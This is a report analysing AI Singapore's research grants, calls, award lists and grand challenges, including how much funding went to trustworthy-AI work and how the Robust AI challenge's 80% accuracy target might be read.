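# AI Singapore's research grants and grand challenges, and their support for trustworthy AI

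## How AI Singapore is funded and how its grant calls work

AI Singapore is Singapore's national research and development programme in artificial intelligence. The National Research Foundation (NRF), the department of the Prime Minister's Office that funds national research programmes, announced it on 3 May 2017 with up to S$150 million over five years. The launch announcement, *AI.SG* (2017), now hosted by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), set three objectives: to use AI on problems such as rush-hour traffic and the care of an ageing population, to build scientific capability, and to get companies to adopt the technology. It already named "explainable" AI as an example of the science to fund, alongside computing hardware and cognitive science.

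The National University of Singapore (NUS) hosts AI Singapore and is legally the same entity. The terms and conditions for AI Singapore's research grants (AI Singapore, 2020) define it as NUS acting through a programme run from the university's deputy president's office. The terms also name a second funder, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, which gave its approval in October 2019. The other early research partners were Nanyang Technological University (NTU), Singapore Management University (SMU), the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) and the public research agency A*STAR, according to OpenGov Asia's *Deepening national AI capabilities* (2018).

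The programme began with three divisions, called pillars. The research pillar funds fundamental work. The technology pillar runs the grand challenges, which are larger awards that each focus on one practical goal. The innovation pillar matches companies with researchers and trains engineers. AI Singapore has since added pillars for software products, talent development and governance. The governance pillar supports research on fairness, accountability and safety.

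A few terms recur in the calls. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or deliberately altered. Explainability is how well people can learn why a model gave a particular output. Trustworthy AI is AI that is robust, explainable, fair, private and safe to rely on.

Two of the research pillar's five focus areas concern trustworthy AI. In a presentation, AI Singapore (2020) listed "trustworthy and explainable AI" and "privacy-aware AI" alongside AI that learns from small datasets, AI that collaborates with people, and AI that keeps learning after its initial training. It gave largely economic reasons for the two areas. It said that trustworthy AI would speed up adoption and build on Singapore's "trust" brand, and that regulators and consumers were demanding privacy.

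### From proposal to award

In a grant call, AI Singapore invites proposals on stated themes and caps the funding for each project. The rules for the 2022 call, which AI Singapore (2024) last revised in January 2024, required funded research to develop new methods and algorithms, not solutions for a single domain, and to be motivated by a practical need. Each proposal also had to address one of four themes, which AI Singapore called visions.

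The principal investigator (PI), who leads the project, needed a full-time post at a Singapore university or public research institute. Full-time meant at least nine months of service a year in Singapore or a 75% appointment. The PI also needed a strong publication record in AI and experience of leading research teams. Co-PIs needed the same kind of post but not the AI record, so a lawyer or a biologist could be one. Hospital researchers could apply as PI or co-PI only if they held a joint appointment of at least 25% at a university or institute. Everyone else, including start-ups and other companies, could take part only as collaborators, who received none of the grant. The PI had to commit at least 20% of working time to the project and each co-PI at least 10%.

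Institutions had quotas too. NUS, NTU and A*STAR could each submit five proposals, and the smaller universities four each. Every proposal needed its institution's endorsement, so a university with more proposals than its quota allowed had to choose among them before submitting any to AI Singapore.

The case for support could be up to ten pages long, and AI Singapore reserved the right to reject badly formatted ones without reading them. Applicants also wrote up to one page, not counted toward that limit, on the possible ethical and social harms of their research and how they would reduce them.

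AI Singapore then judged proposals on six criteria:

- scientific quality
- novelty
- feasibility
- the suitability and track record of the PI and team
- impact on the field of AI
- whether the requested resources suited the work

The guidelines do not weight the six criteria. Impact could include conference papers, intellectual property, deployed technology or trained staff. None of the criteria mentions safety, fairness or robustness. Trustworthy AI was therefore included in the competition through the themes, and a team proposing AI for chemistry was not assessed on trustworthiness beyond its ethics page. The research pillar's scientific committee or AI Singapore's international advisory panel assessed proposals together with AI Singapore. Applicants could not appeal.

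Finding the assessors took a long time. The call came out in December 2022, and submissions closed on 28 March 2023, after an extension meant to attract more good proposals. AI Singapore eventually scheduled the results for 23 February 2024, almost eleven months after the deadline, and the start of work for 1 April 2024, about sixteen months after the call came out. In a footnote, it attributed the delay to "unforeseen challenges in arrangement of an international panel". For the next call, in 2024, AI Singapore planned only three months between deadline and result.

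### What a grant pays for

A project budget has five headings: staff, equipment, other operating expenses, overseas travel and research scholarships. AI Singapore's *Guidelines for the Management of Research Grants* (2020) bars grants from paying investigators' salaries, hiring substitutes to do their teaching, or covering rent, office furniture, legal fees or business meals. In practice, a grant pays for research staff, students and equipment, while the university pays the investigators. Grants also cannot cover patent filing, even though the scheme counts intellectual property as a form of impact.

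Every ceiling in the 2022 call and later ones includes 30% for indirect research costs (IRC), the part of a grant that pays the host institution's overheads. AI Singapore's guidelines do not state what the 30% is a percentage of. Another Singapore public grant does: IAL's *Harmonized Grant Agreement*, from the Institute for Adult Learning, sets indirect cost at up to 30% of eligible direct cost. If AI Singapore uses the same basis, a project at a S$1 million ceiling has

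S$1,000,000 ÷ 1.3 ≈ S$769,000

for research, and about S$231,000 goes to overheads. If the 30% applied to the whole award, only S$700,000 would remain. Scholarships change the sum, because they attract no overhead. A team that spent S$200,000 on scholarships would divide the remaining S$800,000 by 1.3, which gives about S$615,000, and would have some S$815,000 for research in all. The rate has also varied between schemes: the call for the health grand challenge, in NUS's *AI Singapore AI in Health Grand Challenge*, included 20%.

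AI Singapore reimburses host institutions for what their projects have already spent. Every six months, the institution submits a claim with accounts certified by its chief financial officer and a report on performance indicators. The institution's research director can approve transfers between budget headings up to a cumulative 10% of direct costs. AI Singapore must approve transfers beyond that limit and any change to the scientific objectives.

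The host institution must send a progress report each year. For the 2022 call, this report had to describe the project's five most significant works, or three in the first year. A final report is due within two months of the end of the grant. For three years afterwards, the institutions send annual updates on the agreed indicators. A PI who misses the final report deadline cannot lead a new application until a year after the overdue report arrives.

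Two publication rules make the programme easier for outsiders to study. Papers must be openly available within twelve months of publication, and they must acknowledge the NRF with an award number. The number combines a code for the scheme, such as RP for the research programme or GC for a grand challenge, with a year and a serial number, as in AISG-RP-2018-008. Anyone can therefore trace a paper to its grant if the researchers cited the number.

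### The calls compared

AI Singapore numbers its main research calls, and the 2022 call was the fifth. AI Singapore's *Sixth Call For AI Research Proposal* (2024) gives terms only for the fifth and sixth calls, so the table has none for 2019 and 2020. The 2018 terms come from OpenGov Asia's report, and the 2021 themes come from A*STAR's *Grant Awards*, a page about that agency's own winning projects. Two further AI Singapore calls, the *AI Governance Research Grant Call* (2023) and the *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025), involved the governance pillar.

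| Call | Themes | Ceiling per project, with overheads | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Machine learning, computer vision, language processing, human–AI collaboration; robustness and explainability among the named topics | S$500,000, or S$1 million for teams from several institutions | Up to 3 years |
| 2019, 2020 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 2021 | Continuous learning; resource efficiency; an open theme | Not listed | Not listed |
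| 2022 | False information; "human omnitasking"; removing digital footprints; AI for science | S$5 million | Up to 5 years |
| 2023 (governance) | Should people trust AI? Will they? | S$300,000 for one PI, S$800,000 for larger teams | Up to 3 years |
| 2024 | False information | S$1 million | Up to 3 years |
| 2025 (joint) | Discrimination; copyright; social resilience; control of agents | S$1.2 million: S$900,000 technical, S$300,000 social sciences and humanities | Up to 3 years |

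The place of trustworthy AI in these themes has changed more than once. In 2018 AI Singapore included robustness and explainability in an open-ended list of interests, alongside learning from small data and machine creativity, but reserved no money for them. By 2021 neither of the two named themes concerned trust, although teams could still propose such work under the open theme.

The 2022 call focused on privacy. Under the vision "Removing Unwanted Digital Footprints", AI Singapore sought methods of machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. It cited the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law. Deleting a person's record from a database does not delete what a model learned from it, so the call covered both algorithms for removal and ways for an outsider to check that an organisation had carried out a removal request. AI Singapore noted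 that the same methods could also remove data that an attacker had planted in a training set.

In the rest of the 2022 call, trust was part of some other goal. "Human omnitasking" meant AI that helps people do several things at once, and one of AI Singapore's own examples was attending online meetings while driving. Trustworthy and explainable AI was one of its four research topics. The vision on false information was mostly about using AI to detect deepfakes and disinformation, which does not in itself make the AI trustworthy. But AI Singapore also invited work on detectors that withstand evasion and can point to the pixels or words that gave a fake away, which is robustness and explainability research. The 2024 call kept only this vision, with the same three groups of research topics and a fifth as much money per project.

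The 2023 governance call had trustworthy AI in its title theme but sought a different kind of researcher: anthropologists, economists, lawyers and philosophers. AI Singapore told technical applicants that interdisciplinary proposals were more likely to succeed. The 2025 joint call required each proposal to include both a technical team and a social-science or humanities team. If overheads are again 30% of direct costs, the technical team could spend at most about S$692,000 on research, and the other team at most about S$231,000.

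One of the 2025 themes, "Control of Agents", comes closest to what AI safety researchers study. An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal with limited supervision, for example by operating software or a robot. AI Singapore wanted technical measures for assessing how agents perform, combined with rules on who is responsible for what they do. It highlighted agents that interact with robots and other connected devices. It divided the theme into "alignment and safety", "communication" and "evaluation and trust". Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its designers and users intend.

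AI Singapore committed little to alignment in this call. The topic appears in only one of the four themes in the table, where it shares one of three sub-themes with safety. AI Singapore set no quota for any theme or sub-theme, so its rules allowed it to award the whole budget to work on copyright and bias. The call closed on 22 July 2025, with results planned for November and projects due to start on 1 January 2026.

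AI Singapore has also run joint calls with other countries. *Anchoring Deep National Capabilities in AI* (Teddy-Ang, 2023) lists one with South Korea on energy-efficient buildings and one with Israel on security and fraud prevention. A second Korean call, on deepfake detection, closed in June 2025, according to the grant-listing site fundsforNGOs. Teddy-Ang, then AI Singapore's director of operations, also described the NRF AI Investigatorship, which funds an established researcher rather than a theme. It provides S$3.25 million over five years for high-risk work, more than three times the ceiling of the 2024 call.

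The latest project call on AI Singapore's website is the joint call of 2025. The scheme AI Singapore opened in 2026 is for master's students in fundamental AI research and has an August intake (AI Singapore, *AISG Accelerated Masters Programme Application Guidelines*, 2026).

### Other national funding

AI Singapore is one of several channels for public AI research funding in Singapore. In January 2026 the minister for digital development and information, Josephine Teo, announced S$1 billion for public AI research over 2025 to 2030, as reported in The Star's *Singapore to invest RM3.3bil over five years to boost AI public research*. The government had spent over S$500 million between 2019 and 2023. It will use part of the new money to set up a few large research centres inside public institutions. Their priorities are resource-efficient AI, responsible AI, new AI methods, and general-purpose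 AI.

Responsible AI has no settled meaning in these plans. The Star's report describes it as designing systems that guard against malicious use, such as producing harmful content. A year earlier, in ETHOS's *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* (2025), officials from the ministry and the NRF linked it to attacks on AI models and the difficulty of understanding how models make decisions, which is closer to robustness and explainability. The centres could address one meaning and neglect the other. The published figures do not break down the S$1 billion by priority.

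AI for science, one of AI Singapore's four visions in 2022, now has its own programme. The National Research Foundation (NRF) runs the S$120 million AI-for-Science initiative and named its first eight projects in June 2026 (*NRF announces eight inaugural projects under the AI-for-Science (AI4S) Initiative*, 2026). Most concern materials, medicine or farming. One, which Imperial College London's Singapore centre leads with NUS, bears directly on trust. Its researchers are building tools to check, sometimes by formal proof, that computer programs, including those written by AI, behave as intended. The initiative also offers smaller exploratory grants of up to S$2 million over two to three years, according to C2D3's *Restricted call*, a notice for researchers at Cambridge.

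The Digital Trust Centre at NTU overlaps most with AI Singapore's trustworthy AI work. Its *Grant Calls* page lists four areas: analysing data without exposing it, verifying identity, secure computing across many machines, and testing products for accreditation. A separate *Research Grant Call* invited work on false outputs from generative AI, fairness, explainability and robustness. NUS's *external grants* list includes a Digital Trust Centre award of S$1.3 million for federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling the underlying data. AI Singapore might fund the same project under its privacy heading, so counting only AI Singapore's grants understates what the country spends on trustworthy AI.

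## Who received the research grants and how many concern trustworthy AI

AI Singapore made at least 21 awards in its main research calls of 2018 to 2021. Its website lists 19 of them on index pages, each named after its first entry. *Conversational Question Answering* lists seven of the eight awards from 2018. *An end-to-end Adaptive AI-Assisted 3H Care (A3C) system* lists the eighth and all six from 2019. *Self-aware Continuous Learning Models* lists one award from 2020 and three of the four from 2021. Two more projects from the 2020 call appear elsewhere. NUS also lists two awards that match the 2022 call.

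Few grant amounts are public, and those in the table come from universities and investigators. Dashes mark details that were not found. The last column is based on a counting rule explained below.

| Call | Project | Lead investigator | Amount | Trust-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rationalizing Deep Learning Model Decisions | Wynne Hsu, NUS | — | Yes |
| 2018 | PAT-AI: Privacy-Aware Transparency for AI in Singapore | Yair Zick, NUS | — | Yes |
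| 2018 | Conversational Question Answering | — | — | No |
| 2018 | Embedding Knowledge into Learning | — | — | No |
| 2018 | Targeting High Productivity Workforces via Data-Centric Transfer Optimization | — | — | No |
| 2018 | Enabling Spiking Neuromorphic Computation with On-Board Learning | — | — | No |
| 2018 | One-Shot Learning | — | — | No |
| 2018 | Advancing Dense Prediction Methods for Visual Scene Understanding | — | — | No |
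| 2019 | Explaining AI with the Right Level of Abstraction | Sun Jun, SMU | — | Yes |
| 2019 | New Directions in Adversarial Machine Learning | Bo An, NTU | — | Yes |
| 2019 | Noisy distributed learning on noisy data | — | — | Borderline |
| 2019 | Assistive AI with Artificial Theories of Mind and Body | — | — | No |
| 2019 | Learning To Anticipate Human Actions | — | — | No |
| 2019 | Towards Improved Grammatical Error Correction | — | — | No |
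| 2020 | TrustFUL: Trustworthy Federated Ubiquitous Learning | Liu Yang, NTU | S$6.9 million | Yes |
| 2020 (probable) | Toward Trustable Model-Centric Sharing for Collaborative Machine Learning | Ng See-Kiong, NUS | — | Yes |
| 2020 | The "Other Me": Human-Centered AI Assistance In Situ | David Hsu, NUS | S$9.9 million | No |
| 2021 | Self-aware Continuous Learning Models | Li Xiaoli, A*STAR | — | No |
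| 2021 | Memory-efficient Online Continuous Object Recognition on Video Streams | Zhang Mengmi and Sun Ying, A*STAR | — | No |
| 2021 | Towards Artificial General Intelligence with Heterogeneous Meta-Learning | — | — | No |
| 2021 | On the Completeness of Self-Supervised Learning | — | — | No |
| 2022 | Removing Unwanted Digital Footprints | —, NUS | S$2.6 million | Yes |
| 2022 | A Pre-trained Multimodal Commonsense Transformer for Human Omnitasking | —, NUS | S$4.2 million | No |

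Award numbers helped to fill the gap in 2020. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges award AISG2-RP-2020-019, which belongs to TrustFUL, an NTU project on federated learning. *Research Grants*, a list of the grants held by one of the project's co-PIs, gives the exact sum as S$6,883,200 for 2021 to 2025. AI Singapore's *AI Models that Protect your Privacy* names Liu Yang as the lead investigator. The other addition is Ng See-Kiong's project at NUS, described in AI Singapore's *Creating Better Machine Learning Models through Sharing*, which has partners at SMU, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of California, Berkeley. Like TrustFUL, the project began in 2021 and was to run for four years, so it probably came from the same call.

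More awards from that call may exist. The serial numbers seem to continue from one call to the next. Wynne Hsu's 2018 project is number 008, according to AI Singapore's *Rationalising Deep Learning Model Decisions*, and the eight awards of 2018 and six of 2019 would take the series to 014. The "Other Me" project is 016 and TrustFUL is 019, which leaves 015, 017 and 018 without a known project. Ng's project probably has one of these numbers. The other two could belong to untraced awards or unfunded proposals.

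Of the 23 awards in the table, 11 have a known lead institution. NUS leads six, NTU and A*STAR two each, and SMU one. NUS and NTU together lead eight of the 11, and AI Singapore's website now names both as its hosts. NUS publishes more about its grants than the others do, which probably inflates its share.

The table also leaves out funding for individuals rather than projects. Teddy-Ang lists three NRF AI Fellows from 2019 (Angela Yao, Arnab Bhattacharya and Kuldeep Meel), all at NUS. AI Singapore had awarded 45 PhD fellowships by the end of 2023, 31 of them to students who were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

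### How many concern trustworthy AI

This report counts an award as concerning trustworthy AI if its title presents explainability, transparency, privacy, security, robustness, fairness or trust as the subject of study. The count relies on titles, though they are a crude guide, because they are available for every award and full descriptions are not.

Four of the 19 awards on the index pages concern trustworthy AI, and two of those are about explaining models. AI Singapore's *Rationalizing Deep Learning Model Decisions* describes Wynne Hsu's plan to explain how models classify medical images, with a team that included Wong Tien Yin of the Singapore National Eye Centre. Sun Jun of SMU, with Lu Wei of SUTD, proposed to reduce complicated models to simpler ones that people can understand, according to AI Singapore's *Explaining AI with the Right Level of Abstraction*. Yair Zick's PAT-AI covers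 both transparency and privacy, because explaining a decision to one person can reveal data about another.

Bo An's project at NTU is on adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to a model's input or training data that make it fail. Bo An won the grant in October 2019 with two researchers based in the United States, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Milind Tambe, according to AI Singapore's *To guard against AI attacks first think like a baddie*.

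The project on noisy data is harder to classify. Robustness includes coping with noisy inputs, but noise is also an ordinary problem in statistics and engineering, and a researcher can work on it without trying to make AI safer to rely on. The table below therefore gives a strict count that excludes this project and a broad count that includes it.

| Awards included | Total | Strict count | Broad count |
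|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021, index pages only | 19 | 4 (21%) | 5 (26%) |
| Adding TrustFUL and Ng's project | 21 | 6 (29%) | 7 (33%) |
| Adding the two known 2022 awards | 23 | 7 (30%) | 8 (35%) |
| Adding four Kickstarter awards from 2019 | 27 | 8 (30%) | 9 (33%) |

The Kickstarter awards were a separate set of four small grants. One of them, ESCAI, concerned trustworthy AI. The project was about secure collaborative learning and was undertaken because, according to AI Singapore's *ESCAI*, existing methods could leak sensitive information and were open to interference by attackers. The other three dealt with DNA modifications, artificial creativity and "wicked problems".

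Adding the two awards for 2020 raises the strict share from 21% to 29%, so the result depends a good deal on which awards can be traced. If the two unexplained serial numbers belong to real awards, the share for 2018 to 2021 would be 26% (6 of 23) if neither concerns trust and 35% if both do. A fair estimate is between a quarter and a third.

That is less than one might expect from AI Singapore's research plan. Two of its five focus areas, which were unchanged in December 2023, concern trustworthy AI, so an even spread of projects would put 40% in those two. But AI Singapore never promised an even spread, and some projects fit more than one area.

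The share of awards concerning trustworthy AI also varied by call: two of eight in 2018, two of six in 2019, two of the three known from 2020, and none of four in 2021. The 2021 result fits that year's call, in which only the open theme left room for such work.

### What the titles miss

Counting projects by AI Singapore's own subject labels works less well than counting by title. AI Singapore labelled Zick's project "privacy & transparency", and its labels for *New Directions in Adversarial Machine Learning* include "adversarial examples". But Wynne Hsu's project has only the label "machine learning", and Sun Jun's has "knowledge representation and reasoning" and "reasoning under uncertainty". A count by label would therefore miss these last two projects, which are both on explainability.

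A project can also be relevant to trustworthy AI without its title showing it. Li Xiaoli's 2021 project is about models that keep learning, but A*STAR says one of its aims is to detect data unlike anything in a model's training. A model that can recognise unfamiliar inputs is less likely to make confident mistakes on them, so this is partly robustness research. The omnitasking project from the 2022 call has a similar aim. Including both would raise the broad count to 10 of 23, or 43%, and the descriptions of other projects might add more.

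Conversely, the paper by Wang and colleagues, which acknowledges the TrustFUL award, is about using AI in crowdsourcing. It credits several other funders, including two Chinese government programmes, so the grant paid for only part of the work. According to the acknowledgement, DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, funded the award alongside the NRF.

The word "trustworthy" in a title can mean several things. Yu Han, who co-founded the TrustFUL laboratory, wants models that are fair, interpretable and robust as well as private. In the laboratory's work with eight hospitals, fairness meant paying each hospital according to how useful its data was. Ng's project likewise aims to reward participants in proportion to their contributions. By contrast, AI fairness researchers usually study whether a model treats groups of people differently.

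### The money and the NUS laboratory

Counting titles gives every award the same weight, but the awards differ greatly in size. The highest funding ceiling in the 2018 call was S$1 million per award, so that year's eight awards could have totalled at most S$8 million. In 2021, a single NUS laboratory received more than S$8 million.

The NUS Artificial Intelligence Laboratory won S$9.9 million over four years, the largest known award from the main calls. NUS Computing (2021) describes three pillars of the laboratory's research, which are interactive AI, embodied AI and trustworthy AI, and lists AI ethics among the subjects the money would support. Someone classifying grants by the recipient's stated interests could count all of this money, or a third of it, as funding for trustworthy AI.

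The count treats the grant for "The 'Other Me'" as unrelated to trust, although some of the work on ethics may well fall under the grant. David Hsu, the laboratory's director, said the grant "supports the first pillar, which is interactive AI." The project is about wearable assistants. An assistant in a pair of smart glasses might guide someone through assembling furniture, train a surgeon in a new procedure or help a blind person around an unfamiliar building. NUS Computing says such assistants should be as reliable as human ones, but the abilities it lists are seeing, hearing, communicating, reasoning, learning and adapting, which mostly concern capability.

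The share of funding that goes to trustworthy AI depends most on how much of the NUS laboratory's grant is counted. The four awards in the table with public amounts total about S$23.6 million. TrustFUL and the digital-footprints project account for S$9.5 million of that, or 40%. Adding a third of the NUS laboratory's grant would raise the share to 54%, and adding all of it would raise it to 82%.

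The 40% figure is based on only four large awards, all from 2020 or later, and leaves out Ng's project because its amount is unknown, so it is not an estimate for the whole programme. It does show that some trust-related projects received large grants. TrustFUL alone received more than three times the maximum that the two trust-related projects of 2018 could have received together.

### The 2022 call and later ones

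NUS lists two five-year AI Singapore grants that began on 1 April 2024, the start date for projects under the 2022 call. Their subjects match two of the call's four themes.

NUS illustrates the S$4.2 million omnitasking project with the example of a tennis coach who has to watch students on different courts. The last of the project's four aims is an "explainable and trustworthy" way for people and AI to work together, using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system behaves as specified. NUS does not say how the money is divided among the aims, but an equal split would put about S$1 million into this one.

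The S$2.6 million project on digital footprints is entirely about privacy. Its researchers are to work on both parts of the call's theme, removal and outside checking, without disrupting AI systems already in use. AI Singapore had funded work on this problem before the problem became a theme of its own. Ng's project included machine unlearning so that participants who regretted sharing data could withdraw.

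The same NUS institute gets more money for trust-related work from the Digital Trust Centre than from AI Singapore. Besides the S$1.3 million federated learning grant, the centre is paying S$2 million for a toolkit that uses simulated users to test explanation methods, few of which have been tested with real users.

The traceable public record of the 2022 call includes no winners at other institutions and no awards under its themes of false information and AI for science. No list of winners has been found for the 2024 call on false information or the 2025 joint call. If the 2025 projects started on schedule, they have been running for most of a year. Without the winners' names, outsiders cannot tell whether any of their funding went to the theme on controlling AI agents.

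### Governance awards

The governance pillar's awards need a separate count because they mostly fund research on how people respond to AI, not how to build it. AI Singapore's ATTAIN*SG lists seven. Four mention trust in their titles: a study of public trust in autonomous vehicles, one of trust in AI at workplaces, experiments that measure trust through people's actions, and a comparison of policies for building trust in Singapore and the rest of Asia. The other three concern AI-generated advertising, public attitudes to AI and communication with machines, and what happens to workers when employers require them to use AI.

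People's trust in a system may not match its trustworthiness. Researchers could find a way to make passengers more comfortable in a driverless car without making the car safer, or find that people distrust a system that works well. Adding these seven awards to the technical total would give 11 trust-related titles among 30 awards under the strict rule, but it would combine research on whether people trust a system with research on whether the system is trustworthy.

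The seven grants probably came from a governance call in 2021, because AI Singapore's *AI Governance Research Grant Call Awardees* is headed with that year. Their amounts are not known. If the 2023 governance call's highest limit of S$800,000 per grant had applied, the seven would have totalled at most S$5.6 million, a little over half the NUS laboratory's grant.

### Joint awards with other countries

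One international project has trustworthiness as a central aim. AI Singapore's *AISG Research Collaborative Project with US-NSF Researchers* describes work by Jie Zhang of NTU and Zhiguang Cao of SMU with a team at MIT led by Jacob Andreas, under a partnership with researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation. The researchers want people to be able to state planning problems, such as scheduling or delivery routes, in ordinary language.

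Their system would first check whether a request makes sense as a mathematical problem and ask the user about anything missing or contradictory. It would then test the formulation, choose a suitable solving method and explain the answer. The researchers also plan to study how the neural networks that solve the problems work internally. AI Singapore presents trustworthiness here as a way to make both countries more technologically competitive, much as it had earlier linked trust to adoption and Singapore's reputation.

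The awards with New Zealand are about applications in health. AI Singapore's *Announcing the Grant Awardees of the Singapore* names three teams, each with up to S$1.33 million and NZ$4 million over three years:

- Saima Hilal of NUS and Lynette Tippett of the University of Auckland are developing a dementia risk score for use in clinics.
- Dai Bing Tian of SMU and Hamish Jamieson of the University of Otago are using AI to help assess older people and plan their care.
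- Liu Yong of A*STAR and Binh Nguyen of Victoria University of Wellington are building a platform to monitor cognitive health remotely.

None of the three titles counts as trustworthy AI research under the counting rule, although a clinic would need good evidence that a dementia score was reliable before using it on patients.

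## The grand challenges in health, robust vision and materials

In a grand challenge, AI Singapore and its partners set a measurable goal for a practical problem and pay several teams to compete to reach it. In the ordinary research calls, applicants choose their own goals within a theme. In the AI Singapore presentation *AI in Health Grand Challenge*, Berger (2019) said the challenges should produce breakthroughs that could transform a whole sector.

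AI Singapore lists four grand challenges. The one on education was to find how AI could improve young pupils' speaking ability in their mother tongue by 20% in two years. The table compares the other three.

| Challenge | Target | Proposals | Teams chosen | First stage, per team | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, opened 2018 | Stop or slow disease progression and complications by 20% in five years | 11 | 3 | Up to S$5 million, 2 years | Up to S$20 million for one team, 3 years |
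| Robust AI, opened 2022 | Recover at least 80% of original accuracy after physical attacks | 7 | 3 | Up to S$4 million, 3 years | Up to S$5 million per selected team, 2 years |
| Materials, opened 2022 | Make materials 50% lighter without losing their useful properties | 9 | 2 | Up to S$4 million, 3 years | Up to S$5 million per selected team, 2 years |

The two challenges of 2022 required a lead investigator with an extensive background in AI and at least one co-investigator who knew the application field. Teams have to show results in an evaluation before the second stage to get the rest of the money.

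### The health challenge

AI Singapore opened the health challenge in June 2018. It wanted AI to help primary care teams treat people with diabetes, high cholesterol or high blood pressure. AI Singapore's *S$35M research funding to leverage AI to reduce risk of diabetes* (2019) cites a health ministry estimate that 1.5 million residents would have these illnesses by 2020. The ministry's Office for Healthcare Transformation helped design the call and assess the applications, and an international panel helped choose the three teams.

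Wynne Hsu of NUS led JARVIS-DHL in partnership with SingHealth, a public healthcare group. Ooi Beng Chin, also of NUS, led Explainable AI as a Service for Community Healthcare. Chunyan Miao of NTU led the third project, the A3C care system, which was to assess patients periodically, spot people at risk before they fell ill, and use games to change their habits.

Published accounts give different sums for the challenge. Each team could receive S$5 million for two years, and one finalist could then receive S$20 million for another three:

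3 × S$5 million + S$20 million = S$35 million

Singapore Management University, a partner in A3C, called it a S$20 million challenge, which matches the finalist's award alone. AI Singapore would spend at most S$35 million, and any one team could receive at most S$25 million.

JARVIS-DHL has the fullest public results. After a year the team had a prototype that estimated a patient's risk of complications over five years and identified the factors behind it, according to AI Singapore's *Ask JARVIS*. Ng (2021), in *JARVISDHL AI for Transforming Chronic Care*, reported several findings from the first stage:

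- A model that predicts heart attacks and similar events in diabetes patients ranked patients by risk better than earlier models did, on SingHealth's diabetes registry and on a second dataset. Ng gave no scores.
- A method for finding similar past patients had an agreement of 0.707 with the judgement of physicians, but only two physicians took part.
- Statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, reduced "bad" cholesterol by 20–30% when local patients started taking them. In clinical trials, whose participants were mostly Caucasian, the reduction was 30–60%.
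- Raising the dose had a larger effect than the trials suggested: a further 12–24%, against about 6% for doubling the dose.

The statin findings could matter to doctors, but they do not show that local patients' bodies respond differently. Patients in ordinary care often take their pills less regularly than trial participants, which could explain at least part of the weaker initial effect.

The second NUS project had explainability in its title, but its team used the term loosely. According to AI Singapore's *Catalysing AI Adoption to Boost Community Healthcare*, the project aimed to make AI understandable and easy to configure for clinicians who are not data scientists. The team's main platform, PANDA, chose models and tuned their settings automatically. This makes AI easier to use but does not show a doctor why a model gave a particular answer, and AI Singapore's account of the first year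 describes no method for doing that. JARVIS-DHL's risk calculator is closer to what researchers usually mean by explainability, because it identifies the factors behind a patient's score.

Ooi's team also ran pilot studies of a food-logging app with several hospitals and built a table-top device, MEDDi, that measures vital signs at home. While the team was still preparing the device for its first outside tests, AI Singapore estimated that MEDDi could meet up to 80% of a patient's healthcare needs at home.

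AI Singapore's pages on the challenge do not name the finalist. Synapxe's *AI Grand Challenge*, a page from the national health technology agency, still describes all three teams as competing. The best clue suggests that JARVIS-DHL was the finalist. In March 2021, as the two-year first stage was ending, Ng presented a plan to test the tools at several clinics from 2022 to 2024 and prepare them for wider use. Those dates roughly fit a three-year second stage, but the other teams may have made similar plans, and a plan does not show that AI Singapore paid for the work.

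The public record includes no results from such a trial and no measurement against the 20% target. The rules also allowed a team to report success without showing that patients had fewer complications, because Berger's list of acceptable outcomes included "surrogate endpoints" and service levels as well as medical results. A surrogate endpoint is a stand-in such as a lower cholesterol reading, which usually changes long before a fall in strokes or amputations can be measured.

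### What the 80% target means

In the slides on diabetes care, Ng also warned about security, noting that researchers had used stickers and graffiti to make a neural network misread stop signs. In December 2022 AI Singapore made this kind of attack the subject of a second competition, the *Robust AI Grand Challenge*, which asked for autonomous vehicles' vision systems to "recover at least 80% of their original accuracy" following adversarial attacks that are both "physical" and "testing-time".

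A "physical" attack changes something in front of the vehicle's sensors, such as a sign or a light. A "testing-time" attack comes after training, which rules out poisoned training data. The target covers three tasks: object detection, stereo depth estimation (judging distance from a pair of cameras) and semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image as road, person, building and so on).

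In its simplest reading, the target is

accuracy under attack ≥ 0.8 × original accuracy

A system that starts at 90% accuracy must therefore return to at least 72% (0.8 × 90%). It would still pass if its error rate rose from 10% to 28%, which is almost three times as many mistakes.

The wording can also be read to mean that a system must recover 80% of the accuracy it lost. If an attack cut accuracy from 90% to 30%, the system would have to regain 48 of the 60 lost percentage points and reach 78%. Xie Xiaofei of SMU, a member of one of the chosen teams, used the first reading in Wiley Industry News' *Robust computer vision systems for autonomous vehicles* (2023). He said that researchers had reached the 80% level on some test benchmarks but not with real-world data.

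The published rules do not specify which attacks count, and this matters more than the percentage. A small sticker is easier to resist than a large one, and an attacker who knows how a defence works can usually do more damage. The participants also had different ideas of what counts as an attack. Xie's example of a threat was another car swerving suddenly towards the vehicle, a driving hazard that would not normally count as an adversarial attack.

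It is also unclear how the judges would combine results. Suppose a system keeps 80% accuracy against nine attacks but falls to zero against a tenth. Its average of 72% would be enough to pass in the example above, even though an attacker who knew about the tenth attack could defeat it every time. The system would fail if the judges used its worst result instead of its average.

It is also unclear whether the "original" accuracy is measured before or after a defence is added. Defences often reduce accuracy on ordinary images. If a defence lowered a system's normal accuracy from 90% to 80%, and the judges took the lower figure as the original, the system would need only 64% under attack instead of 72%. "Accuracy" also means different things across the three tasks. Researchers usually score distance estimates by the size of the error, where a lower number is better, so "80% of the original accuracy"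 needs a further definition for that task. AI Singapore may have given the teams these details privately, but outsiders would need them to judge any claim of success.

### The three vision teams and their papers

The winning teams began work in July 2023, and AI Singapore's *S$20M research funding to address challenges* (2023) describes their plans. The teams differ mainly in what they expect will stop an attacker.

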